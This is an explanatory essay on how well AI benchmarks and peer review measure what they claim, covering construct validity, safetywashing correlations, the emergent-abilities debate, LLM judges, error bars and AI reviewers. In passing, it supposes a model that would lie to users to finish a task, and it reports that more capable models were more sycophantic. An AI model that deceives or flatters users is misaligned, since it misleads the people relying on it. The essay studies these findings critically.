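Researchers often use the TruthfulQA benchmark in experiments on truthfulness and deception. Its 817 questions cover subjects on which many people are mistaken. A question might ask what share of their brains people use, and a model would lose a point for repeating the myth that they use only 10%.

A statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Suppose three models answer the question about brains. The first has learned the myth as fact and repeats it, so it is honest but scores no point. The second and third have learned the right answer and give it, but the third would lie to users in other situations if lying helped it finish a task. A safety researcher would worry about the third model, yet it gets the same score as the second. The first could match that score just by learning more facts.

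Bean, Kearns and colleagues explain in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) that psychologists developed construct validity for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Two of the standard checks need only a set of test scores. Tests of the same property should rank people or models similarly (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should converge to some degree if they all measure mathematical reasoning. An honesty benchmark that ranks models in the same order as a general knowledge test would fail the check for discriminant validity.

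### What 445 published benchmarks left out

Bean and colleagues examined how often published benchmarks meet standards of this kind. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at three machine learning conferences (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) and three language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts in the two fields read the 522, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each paper they kept.

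| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of its construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose tasks only because they were readily available | 12.3% |
| Chose some tasks for that reason | A further 27.0% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

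More than a fifth of the benchmarks had no definition of what they measured. The experts considered 47.8% of the definitions that were given to be contested. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of the total, often had this problem because they tested qualities such as "harmlessness" that people understand in different ways.

Choosing tasks because they are available can bias a benchmark even if every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

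They also assessed GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judged it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. However, models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data. A benchmark's validity also depends on what researchers claim it measures. They sometimes treat GSM8K scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general, which the problems support less well.

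All of these papers had passed peer review, so reviewers and area chairs either missed the gaps or tolerated them. Bean and colleagues did not read the reviews, and their figures can't show which happened. Some gaps were probably tolerated, since Kargaran and colleagues' list of common complaints at ICLR includes missing significance tests and unjustified metrics. The figures also don't show whether review improves benchmarks, since that would require comparing accepted papers with rejected ones.

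The experts' judgements were only moderately consistent. Two people coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The 16% figure for statistics is probably more reliable than the share of contested definitions, because a reader can usually see whether a paper reports error bars.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

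*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure something distinct from general capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. For instance, if a larger model automatically scores higher on an honesty test, its developer can advertise progress on honesty without having worked on it.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on about a dozen capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and applied principal component analysis. The main direction it found accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position along it as its capability score. Finally, they calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.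 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT have a correlation of 81.5%.

| Benchmark | What researchers use it to test | Correlation with capability |
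|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of models on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Fit with human preferences in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Supervision of models on expert-level science | 77.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Bias, where the text supplies the answer | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
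| CrowS-Pairs | American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Bias, where the text leaves the answer open | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The first six benchmarks did not separate safety from capability. By this measure, TruthfulQA was about as similar to a capability test as the two admissions tests are to each other. The sycophancy results are more worrying for safety because more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A developer who reported only the first few rows would seem to be making steady progress on safety.

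BBQ's designers included disambiguated questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. A model can answer the disambiguated questions by reading carefully, but Ren and colleagues found that developers, including Google DeepMind, reported results on them as safety metrics.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and researchers sometimes measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence a model gives its answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident on yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ:

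0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

One model can get a better Brier score than another simply because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy among language models, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, because the model's accuracy stays roughly the same.

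A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be relevant to safety, because users benefit if more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods. But the correlation undermines the claim that a particular technique improved safety, unless its developers also show that general capability stayed about the same. A low correlation doesn't guarantee quality, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have one.

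Some of the lower figures are also imprecise. With 26 models, a standard approximation puts the 95% range for Discrim-Eval's correlation at roughly −10% to 65%, so it could be well above the 40% threshold. The same method gives TruthfulQA a range of about 60% to 90%, entirely above the threshold. The models, such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are now more than two years old, and newer ones might produce different correlations. Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which would keep the figures up to date.

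### The dispute over emergent abilities

A scoring rule can also make a change appear sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that researchers could not predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They added that risks might emerge in the same way, which would make it dangerous to rely on safety tests of small models.

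Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. Models produce text one token at a time, and many benchmarks give credit only if every token is right. If each token has a probability p of being right, and the tokens are independent, the probability of getting all five tokens of an answer right is:

p × p × p × p × p = p⁵

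| Probability that each token is right (p) | Probability of an exact match (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens, 5 × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, the model's accuracy per token rises by 0.2 and it makes one fewer mistake on average, but its exact-match score rises by only 0.03 in the first step and by 0.42 in the last. On a graph of the exact-match scores, the model would seem to have learned the task suddenly, although its accuracy per token had improved steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that the tokens in a real answer are not independent, but found that treating them as independent reproduced the shape of the published results.

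Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.3 would get about one answer in 400 exactly right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about 78% of the time. Readers might conclude that it could not do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced exact matching with a count of the tokens that needed correcting, the same answers showed steady improvement. Even the smallest model scored above chance under exact matching once they used more test questions.

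Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported cases of emergent abilities. More than 92% of these abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two rules. In a more direct test, the emergent abilities of Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they scored the same tasks with the Brier score, which gives credit for assigning more probability to the right option.

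A final experiment was designed to produce "emergent" abilities. Small image classifiers improved smoothly with size when scored on one image at a time, but seemed to improve abruptly when credited only for classifying several images correctly in a row.

Wei and colleagues had already warned in the published version of their paper that exact matching could make gradual improvement look like emergence. They measured how much probability models gave to the correct answers on six BIG-Bench tasks, and found that small models were improving even while their scores stayed close to chance. They also rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained. They concluded that the metric was at best an incomplete explanation.

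Schaeffer and colleagues disputed the kind of evidence Wei and colleagues used in the second check. In simulations, BLEU and one version of ROUGE also fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. A metric that gives partial credit can therefore still create a jump in scores, which weakens this part of Wei and colleagues' case.

TMLR's public reviews of Wei and colleagues' paper have not been checked, so it is unclear whether a reviewer raised the choice of metric or the team examined it unprompted. Either way, the weakness was visible in the paper before its critics wrote about it.

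Papers that criticise published work can do well in peer review. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS. Three years earlier, reviewers there had complained about the novelty of "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses", which refuted 13 defences. Offering a new explanation as well as a criticism may have helped the later paper.

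### Replies to the mirage argument

Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that exact matching is often the right test. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and being close doesn't make 37 more useful. Wei accepted that a smoother metric would be valuable if researchers could use it to predict when exact-match scores would rise, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could. On one BIG-Bench task, transcribing a phonetic alphabet, even the smoother metric had a sharp bend.

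This reply shifts the question from whether the change is sudden to whether anyone can predict it, which matters more for safety. One wrong step may make a whole cyberattack fail, so a model's success rate could rise abruptly even if its skill at each step improves gradually. Smoother metrics would help only if researchers could use them to forecast that rise.

Later work found jumps in ability that remain when the metric is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pre-training loss (how badly they predict text) rather than by size. On some tasks, an ability appeared only once this loss fell below a threshold, even when the metric was continuous.

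*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared copies of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. On an addition task, the copies fell into two clusters, one much better than the other. To check whether exact-match scoring had caused the split, the researchers rescored each answer by the model's worst error on any single token, which changes smoothly as the model improves, and still found two clusters.

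*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, concluded that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but leave others in place. That is a reasonable summary and is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues, who wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities and that only "some previously claimed emergent abilities" seemed to be mirages. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes scoring the same models with both a thresholded and a continuous metric, and treating a jump as genuine only if it appears in both.

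This paper is hard to classify as a success or a failure. The sharp rises in its exact-match scores replicate, and some of its examples still show a sharp rise under a different metric. But later work refuted the assumption that a sharp rise in the score always reflects a sharp change in the model.

### Language models as judges

Exact matching works only if there is a single right answer. To score open-ended answers, such as a reply to a request for dangerous instructions, researchers increasingly use another language model. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of benchmarks used a language model as a judge, including 3.1% where it was the only judge, while 13.0% used human ratings.

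A judge can agree with people most of the time and still give misleading results. Suppose that a judge correctly labels 90% of harmful replies and 90% of harmless ones, and that a model gives harmful replies 4% of the time. The judge will report:

0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.132, or 13.2%

Most of the replies the judge labels harmful are harmless. Suppose a new safety method halves the true rate of harmful replies from 4% to 2%. The reported rate falls only to 11.6%, so the method appears to have removed about an eighth of the harmful replies when it removed half. The judge could also overstate a method's effect. If the method only made the model's replies more polite, and the judge treated politeness as a sign of safety, the reported rate would fall even though the replies were just as harmful.

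Researchers can detect the judge's errors by having people label a sample of the same replies. If only 2% of replies are harmful, a random sample of 50 will contain about one harmful reply, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. Researchers need to include enough harmful and harmless replies from every model in the comparison, and report the judge's errors on each kind separately.

Reviewers sometimes question whether a benchmark or scoring method measures what it is meant to measure, as they did with the spotlight benchmark paper in Jin's study. Human ratings are not always a reliable standard either. For example, there was a dispute over the human evaluation in an ICLR 2025 oral paper.

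Studies of peer review and benchmarks share the weakness of testing their automated methods on few papers. Kargaran and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels on only ten. Bean and colleagues validated their automatic screening on 50, where it scored 84% on a measure that combines missed papers and false inclusions. They used the screening only to exclude papers, and people read all the papers it kept, so its errors could have removed relevant benchmarks but not added irrelevant ones.

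### Small samples without error bars

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its designers could have asked, so a different set would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For a model that passes a share p of n independent questions, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

An approximate 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate.

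One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues classed as emergent, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions, and they noted that this might have made the results noisy. If a model answered 16 of them correctly, its pass rate would be 0.5:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32) = 0.088

The 95% confidence interval would run from about 33% to 67%. With TruthfulQA's 817 questions, the same 50% pass rate would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

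Comparing two models adds uncertainty. If each answers a separate set of 32 questions and passes about half, the standard error of the difference is √(0.088² + 0.088²), or about 0.125. One model would have to lead by about 25 percentage points before the gap was statistically significant at the usual level. Giving both models the same questions often reduces this uncertainty, because some questions are hard for every model and researchers can compare results question by question.

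The standard error formula is misleading when misbehavior is rare, as it often is in safety testing. If none of 32 attempts to make a model misbehave succeeds, the estimated rate and its standard error are both 0, as if the result were certain. But a model that misbehaved 9% of the time would still pass all 32 tests about one time in 20. Researchers could say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 9%, which would be a poor guarantee for a model with millions of users.

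These calculations are simple, and guidance is easy to find. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains to researchers with some training in statistics how to analyse and report evaluation results. An author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a question about whether the paper reports error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support its main claims. The papers Bean and colleagues reviewed date from 2024 or earlier, so the share may be higher than 16% among newer benchmarks.

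Under the same checklist, authors should state what kind of variation their error bars cover, because a correct calculation can cover the wrong kind. The formula above accounts for the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs. In the addition experiments of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a single trained model could have landed in either cluster. Testing that model on thousands of questions could have produced a very small error bar, with no sign that repeating the training might have produced a much better or worse model.

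## Errors that reviewers seldom notice

A reviewer can tell by reading that a paper has no error bars, no adaptive attack or no test on a network with random weights. A mistake in a proof, a table or a program is harder to find, because someone has to redo part of the work. Public reviews can't show how often reviewers miss such mistakes, since a review that overlooks an error looks much like a review of a paper without one. Some researchers have therefore planted errors in papers, so they know what a reviewer ought to find.

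### Errors planted on purpose

Nihar Shah, who studies peer review at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with the programme chairs of a leading AI conference between 2022 and 2024 to test whether reviewers notice errors. According to the slides Shah presented at NeurIPS in 2025, the team created a paper and three variants of it, each with one major error in something the paper claimed as a key contribution. The errors were in the main text, so reviewers who skipped appendices could still have found them. The team collected 79 reviews.

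One error was blatant, one was less apparent and one was extremely subtle. *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025), a student newspaper's report of an earlier talk, gives figures for the blatant one. Fifty-four reviewers did not comment on the part that contained it, 19 thought that part was sound, and one called it "really fishy".

These figures add up to 74, which is puzzling because it would leave only five reviews for the other two errors. The newspaper may have attributed the counts for all three variants to one of them. If so, and if the remaining five reviewers all questioned an error, the total would be only six out of 79, or about 8%.

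A conference paper has several reviewers, which improves the odds a little. Suppose that a paper has four, and that each independently has a 1 in 74 chance of questioning the error. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (73/74)⁴ = 0.05

Even at the more generous rate of six in 79, the chance that any reviewer points out the error is 0.27, so the public record of such a paper would usually contain no sign of it. The record might well contain a reviewer's assurance that the faulty part was sound, which is worse than no comment for anyone who later relies on the reviews.

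Shah's slides list generalisability as an important limitation. Seventy-nine reviews is a reasonable number, but they all concern one paper and three errors, so the result may depend a good deal on that paper's subject or on where the errors were.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) reports an older experiment in medicine with many more reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, to training or a control group, and counted the major and minor errors they detected. Reviewers missed most of the major errors, and training helped only slightly. The problem is therefore not limited to AI conferences, with their heavy workloads. The weak effect of training suggests that reviewers need more than a reminder of what to look for, though longer training might have helped more.

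### A formula for best-of-n sampling

Some influential alignment papers have contained errors of this kind that nobody planted. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (OpenAI, NeurIPS 2020) gave a formula for the effect of best-of-n sampling. In this method, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

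As n grows, the selected answers differ more from what the language model would ordinarily write. Researchers measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the ordinary probability of an answer and q is its probability after selection, the divergence is the average of log(q/p) over the selected answers, in units called nats. The paper gave it as:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

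The formula can be derived by ranking all possible answers by score, with rank u running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If there are so many possible answers that none has a noticeable probability, and no two have the same score, then an ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank. For the best of n answers to have rank u, one of the n must have that rank and the other n − 1 must rank lower. Selection therefore multiplies the likelihood of that rank by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

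For n = 16, the result is:

log 16 − 15/16 = 2.7726 − 0.9375 = 1.8351, or about 1.84 nats

Suppose the model can give only two answers, "yes" and "no", each with probability one half, and the reward model prefers "yes". The best of 16 answers is almost certain to be "yes", so selection roughly doubles the probability of that answer, and the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence can't exceed log 2 for any n, because no probability can rise above 1, but the formula keeps growing with n.

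Later proofs showed that the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. In *Position*, a paper calling for conferences to publish more refutations, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe the bound as loose. They note that other researchers used the formula to study reward model overoptimisation, in which selecting too hard for a high score makes answers worse. They know of no one who has re-examined those studies with the correct divergence.

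The bound is looser when the model has fewer possible answers. With n = 16, the true divergence is 1.73 nats for ten equally likely answers and 1.83 for 100, while the formula gives 1.84. A summary several sentences long can be worded in an enormous number of ways, so the formula is probably accurate for most summaries. It would be much less accurate for short factual answers, for a model that strongly favours a few responses, or for a reward model that often gives ties.

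A study that plots answer quality against divergence might therefore need new calculations, but a finding that people prefer one set of summaries to another would not, because it comes from comparing the summaries themselves. We did not check the 2020 paper or its NeurIPS reviews, so it is unclear how much the paper's conclusions depend on the formula or whether a reviewer questioned it. A reviewer could have found the problem in a few minutes by trying the formula with two answers. Someone who only followed the algebra would have found nothing wrong, because the argument behind the formula is sound for a very large number of answers.

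### Bugs in code

Reviewers can find a formula in the paper, but the code that produced the results is in separate files, if the authors have released it at all, and there may be a lot of it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The typical paper came with 18 code files, and one came with 8,285. Even a reviewer who opens the right file may miss the error, because a line that ruins an experiment can look ordinary.

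*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini, describes a coding error that made a defence against adversarial examples look stronger than it was. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted the defence for 2024. Its evaluation code attacked the model using a workaround that substitutes an approximate gradient when a step has no usable one. The code applied this workaround to a step where it did not belong, so the attack followed the wrong directions. Carlini removed the workaround by changing one line, and the model's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

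The authors replied that the released code was incomplete, and published a new version with a component that the paper had never described. This time the code lacked the workaround in a place that needed it, and Carlini broke the defence by adding it, again in one line. A third version changed about 300 lines, and Carlini broke it by disabling a single line.

The authors said they had left the extra component out of the paper because they lacked space and it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini pointed out that this could not be right, because the first attack should have failed if the defence worked without the component. If the defence needed the component, the paper had omitted something essential, and nobody could have judged the defence from the paper.

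However, the reported results gave reviewers reason to suspect a problem even without the code. Like the paper on error-correcting codes five years earlier, this one reported an impossible result. Accuracy stayed above 60% with an attack budget large enough to turn every image grey, at which point it cannot exceed 10%. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). The authors explained that their defence removed noise from the images. Carlini replied that leaving the images unchanged would then be a more effective attack than the one they had used, so theirs must be very weak.

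The reviews of this paper are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer noticed the impossible figures. The case may also make bugs seem easier to detect than they are. Carlini looked for this one because the results were absurd. A bug that raised a model's accuracy by two percentage points would produce a believable result, and probably nobody would look for it.

### Errors in published papers

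Counting the errors in published papers gives an idea of how many get past reviewers. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, checking 49 papers that used machine learning to predict software defects. They looked only for simple arithmetical and statistical errors and found them in 22 papers. Most were inconsistencies in the confusion matrix, a table that counts a model's right and wrong predictions of each kind. Its entries must agree with one another and with the accuracy figures calculated from them, so a reader can detect some errors without the data.

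Language models have made it possible to count errors in many more papers. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between the text and a table. A second copy reviewed the suspected mistakes, discarded those it considered false alarms, and marked those that might be substantive. The researchers told both copies to ignore matters of judgement, including experimental design.

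| Venue | Average mistakes per paper, first period | Average mistakes per paper, 2025 | Papers with at least one potentially substantive mistake, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.66 per paper. More than half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics. The average rose over time, even when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, so longer appendices are probably not the only cause.

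To see how often the checker was right, the researchers examined 316 flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates hold for the whole collection, the true average is higher than the reported one:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 = 6.5 mistakes per paper

This correction is rough. The hand-checked mistakes all came from papers with at least one potentially substantive flag, and the checker may have been more or less accurate on those papers than usual. Planted mistakes may also be easier or harder to find than real ones.

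The share of papers with a substantive mistake needs to be interpreted more cautiously, because the definition is broad. It includes mistakes that could change some of a paper's results, alter how readers interpret the findings, or confuse readers in a way that is not obvious. For example, one ICLR paper said a standard dataset had 30 million pairs when it has about 0.3 million. Both the checker and a human called this substantive because it could mislead readers, but it does not refute any of the paper's claims about its method. The checker also objected to the kind of error that can invalidate a theorem. A proof about networks that process graphs concluded that two graphs must match node by node, although its assumptions guaranteed only that the two collections of values were the same.

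The figures of 24% to 36% show that ordinary mistakes regularly remain in papers after review at three venues whose reviews are public. They are not estimates of how many papers' main claims are false. They also exclude the weaknesses that made the defences against adversarial examples fail, because the checker ignored experimental design and did not run any code. Reviewers may have pointed out some mistakes that the authors then left in place, and authors may have introduced others while revising. Comparing the flagged mistakes with the reviews and the submitted versions would separate these cases from mistakes that nobody noticed.

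### Invented references

Unlike most of the mistakes described so far, invented references take almost no expertise to find, because anyone can search for a title and see whether the work exists. Language models sometimes cite works that don't exist, and authors who use the models don't always check the citations.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that a company had found invented references in papers at NeurIPS. Some combined parts of several real papers into a believable title and author list. Others altered a real reference, for example by adding a co-author or expanding an initial into a guessed first name. A few were obviously false, with authors called "John Smith" and "Jane Doe". *Science at LLM Speed* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the leaders of ICLR also found invented references in papers submitted to the 2026 conference. Those papers had not yet passed review, so they don't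 show that reviewers missed the errors, whereas the NeurIPS papers might.

The NeurIPS board told Fortune that in 2025 it had instructed reviewers to flag invented references. It also held that such references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. A sarcastically titled post on a statistics blog, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), objected that authors cite earlier work as evidence for their claims, so conferences should treat invented citations like invented experimental results.

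The board is right that a false citation in a paper's introduction doesn't change its experiments. But the comparison with invented results is partly fair when a claim depends on the cited work, for instance when authors cite a study to justify a metric or to show that their baseline is the strongest available. An invented reference also suggests that the authors didn't read part of their own paper carefully, which is a reason to check the rest.

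These references are useful for studying peer review because they are easy to verify. A reviewer might miss a subtle flaw in a proof for lack of time, skill or interest, but lack of skill hardly explains missing "John Smith" and "Jane Doe" listed as authors. Software can check the references in every submission, so conferences don't have to rely on reviewers to do it.

### How many planted errors AI systems find

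Software can also look for harder errors. Shah gave GPT-4 the three versions of the paper that the human reviewers had read. It identified one error consistently, and far more reliably than the reviewers appear to have done. It sometimes found a second when Shah's team steered it towards the right part, and it never found the third.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) caution in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date, since later models have tended to overcome such limitations within months. Their caution also applies to the low scores in other tests of AI reviewers.

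Xi, Rao and colleagues built a larger test, *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of 713 papers with one error each. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 rewrite passages in papers accepted by ICML in 2025 so that a key claim no longer held. After filtering out trivial changes, they asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain an error, starting with the most likely.

| Model | Error among the first 3 passages | Error among the first 10 passages |
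|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Someone who checked all ten of GPT-5's suggestions for every paper would read about 26 passages for each planted error found. Checking only the first three would take about 16 passages per error, but would find half as many errors. Some of the passages without a planted error may contain real mistakes, which the benchmark counts as wrong answers. Bianchi and colleagues found many mistakes in published papers, so the models could be somewhat better than their scores suggest.

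Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models found few flaws when asked to review a paper as a whole, but did better when asked specifically to find errors. They mention a similar result for people, who may assess each criterion less well when they have to consider several at once. Conference review forms combine several criteria, so a separate check for errors might catch more, whether a person or a model does it.

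A more recent test, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), had higher detection rates. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they often missed different ones. The field and the errors differ from those in *FLAWS*, so the two sets of results don't measure how much models improved in a year.

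For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. This is a concern for safety papers, where the most damaging flaw is often a test that was never run. AI reviewers readily ask for standard items such as ablations, but a missing item is harder to notice when only that paper needed it, such as an attack designed for its particular defence.

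Litvak did not measure false alarms, and without them a detection rate can be misleading. A system that called every sentence an error would catch all 100. The papers also had more errors than reviewers ordinarily face, an average of ten each, which might make some easier to find or draw attention away from others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on copies of papers that each contained four planted errors. The reviewers were 4.9 percentage points less likely to detect an error if the most serious of the other three was blatant rather than clear. The 95% confidence interval ran from 11.8 points less likely to 1.2 points more likely, so the difference could be due to chance.

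### AI criticism of real papers

Tests with planted errors have a known answer, but the errors may not resemble those that scientists make. Kim and colleagues instead compared AI and human reviews of real papers. They used the official reviews of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

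GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined correctness, significance and supporting evidence, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated humans, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. About 26% of the issues the AI reviewers raised did not appear in any human review.

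Part of GPT-5.2's lead may come from the review format. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, whereas the human reviewers averaged 8.8 and had no reason to leave out small points. The AI reviewers also had to support each criticism with quotations, while the humans wrote for authors and editors who already knew the paper. Human reviewers might have scored higher if they had been asked for the five most important problems, with evidence.

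The issues that no human raised suggest that adding an AI reviewer would bring up some flaws that would otherwise go unmentioned. It is less clear how many of these flaws would affect whether a paper's main claim holds, because the scientists counted a criticism as significant if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, which is a weaker standard.

Adding several AI reviewers would bring smaller gains. Kim and colleagues found that criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for different human reviewers. Litvak's pooled results show that a second or third system can still catch errors that the first one missed. But if the models all miss the same error, their agreement is poor evidence that a paper is sound, and using several could make a conference too confident.

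Kim and colleagues also identified 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews but not in the human ones. Three of them explained most of the incorrect criticisms: a limited grasp of a subfield's usual methods, losing track of material across long papers and their supplements, and treating minor issues as serious. An AI reviewer might therefore object to a standard procedure, or say that a paper lacks a test that is in its supplement. The area chair would have to recognise these false alarms. Some conferences already use AI reviews on a large scale. AAAI, a major AI conference, produced them for all 22,977 main-track submissions in 2026.

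One way to reduce false alarms is to train a model on valid criticisms. For *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023. Human reviewers wrote 62% of them, and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 judged whether each criticism was sound (it rested on correct premises) and whether it was substantive (it gave at least moderate reason to doubt a main claim or the central evidence for it).

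By this standard, 27.1% of the criticisms were sound and substantive, 27.9% were sound but not substantive, and 45.0% were not sound. The last figure is much higher than the 15.2% of criticisms that graduate students judged misinformed in *ReviewScore*, an earlier study also led by Ryu. One reason is that the new study counted a criticism as sound only if the judge found its premises correct, so the 45.0% includes uncertain cases. That figure also combines human and AI criticisms. GPT-5.4's agreement with human experts was only moderate, about the same as the experts' agreement with one another.

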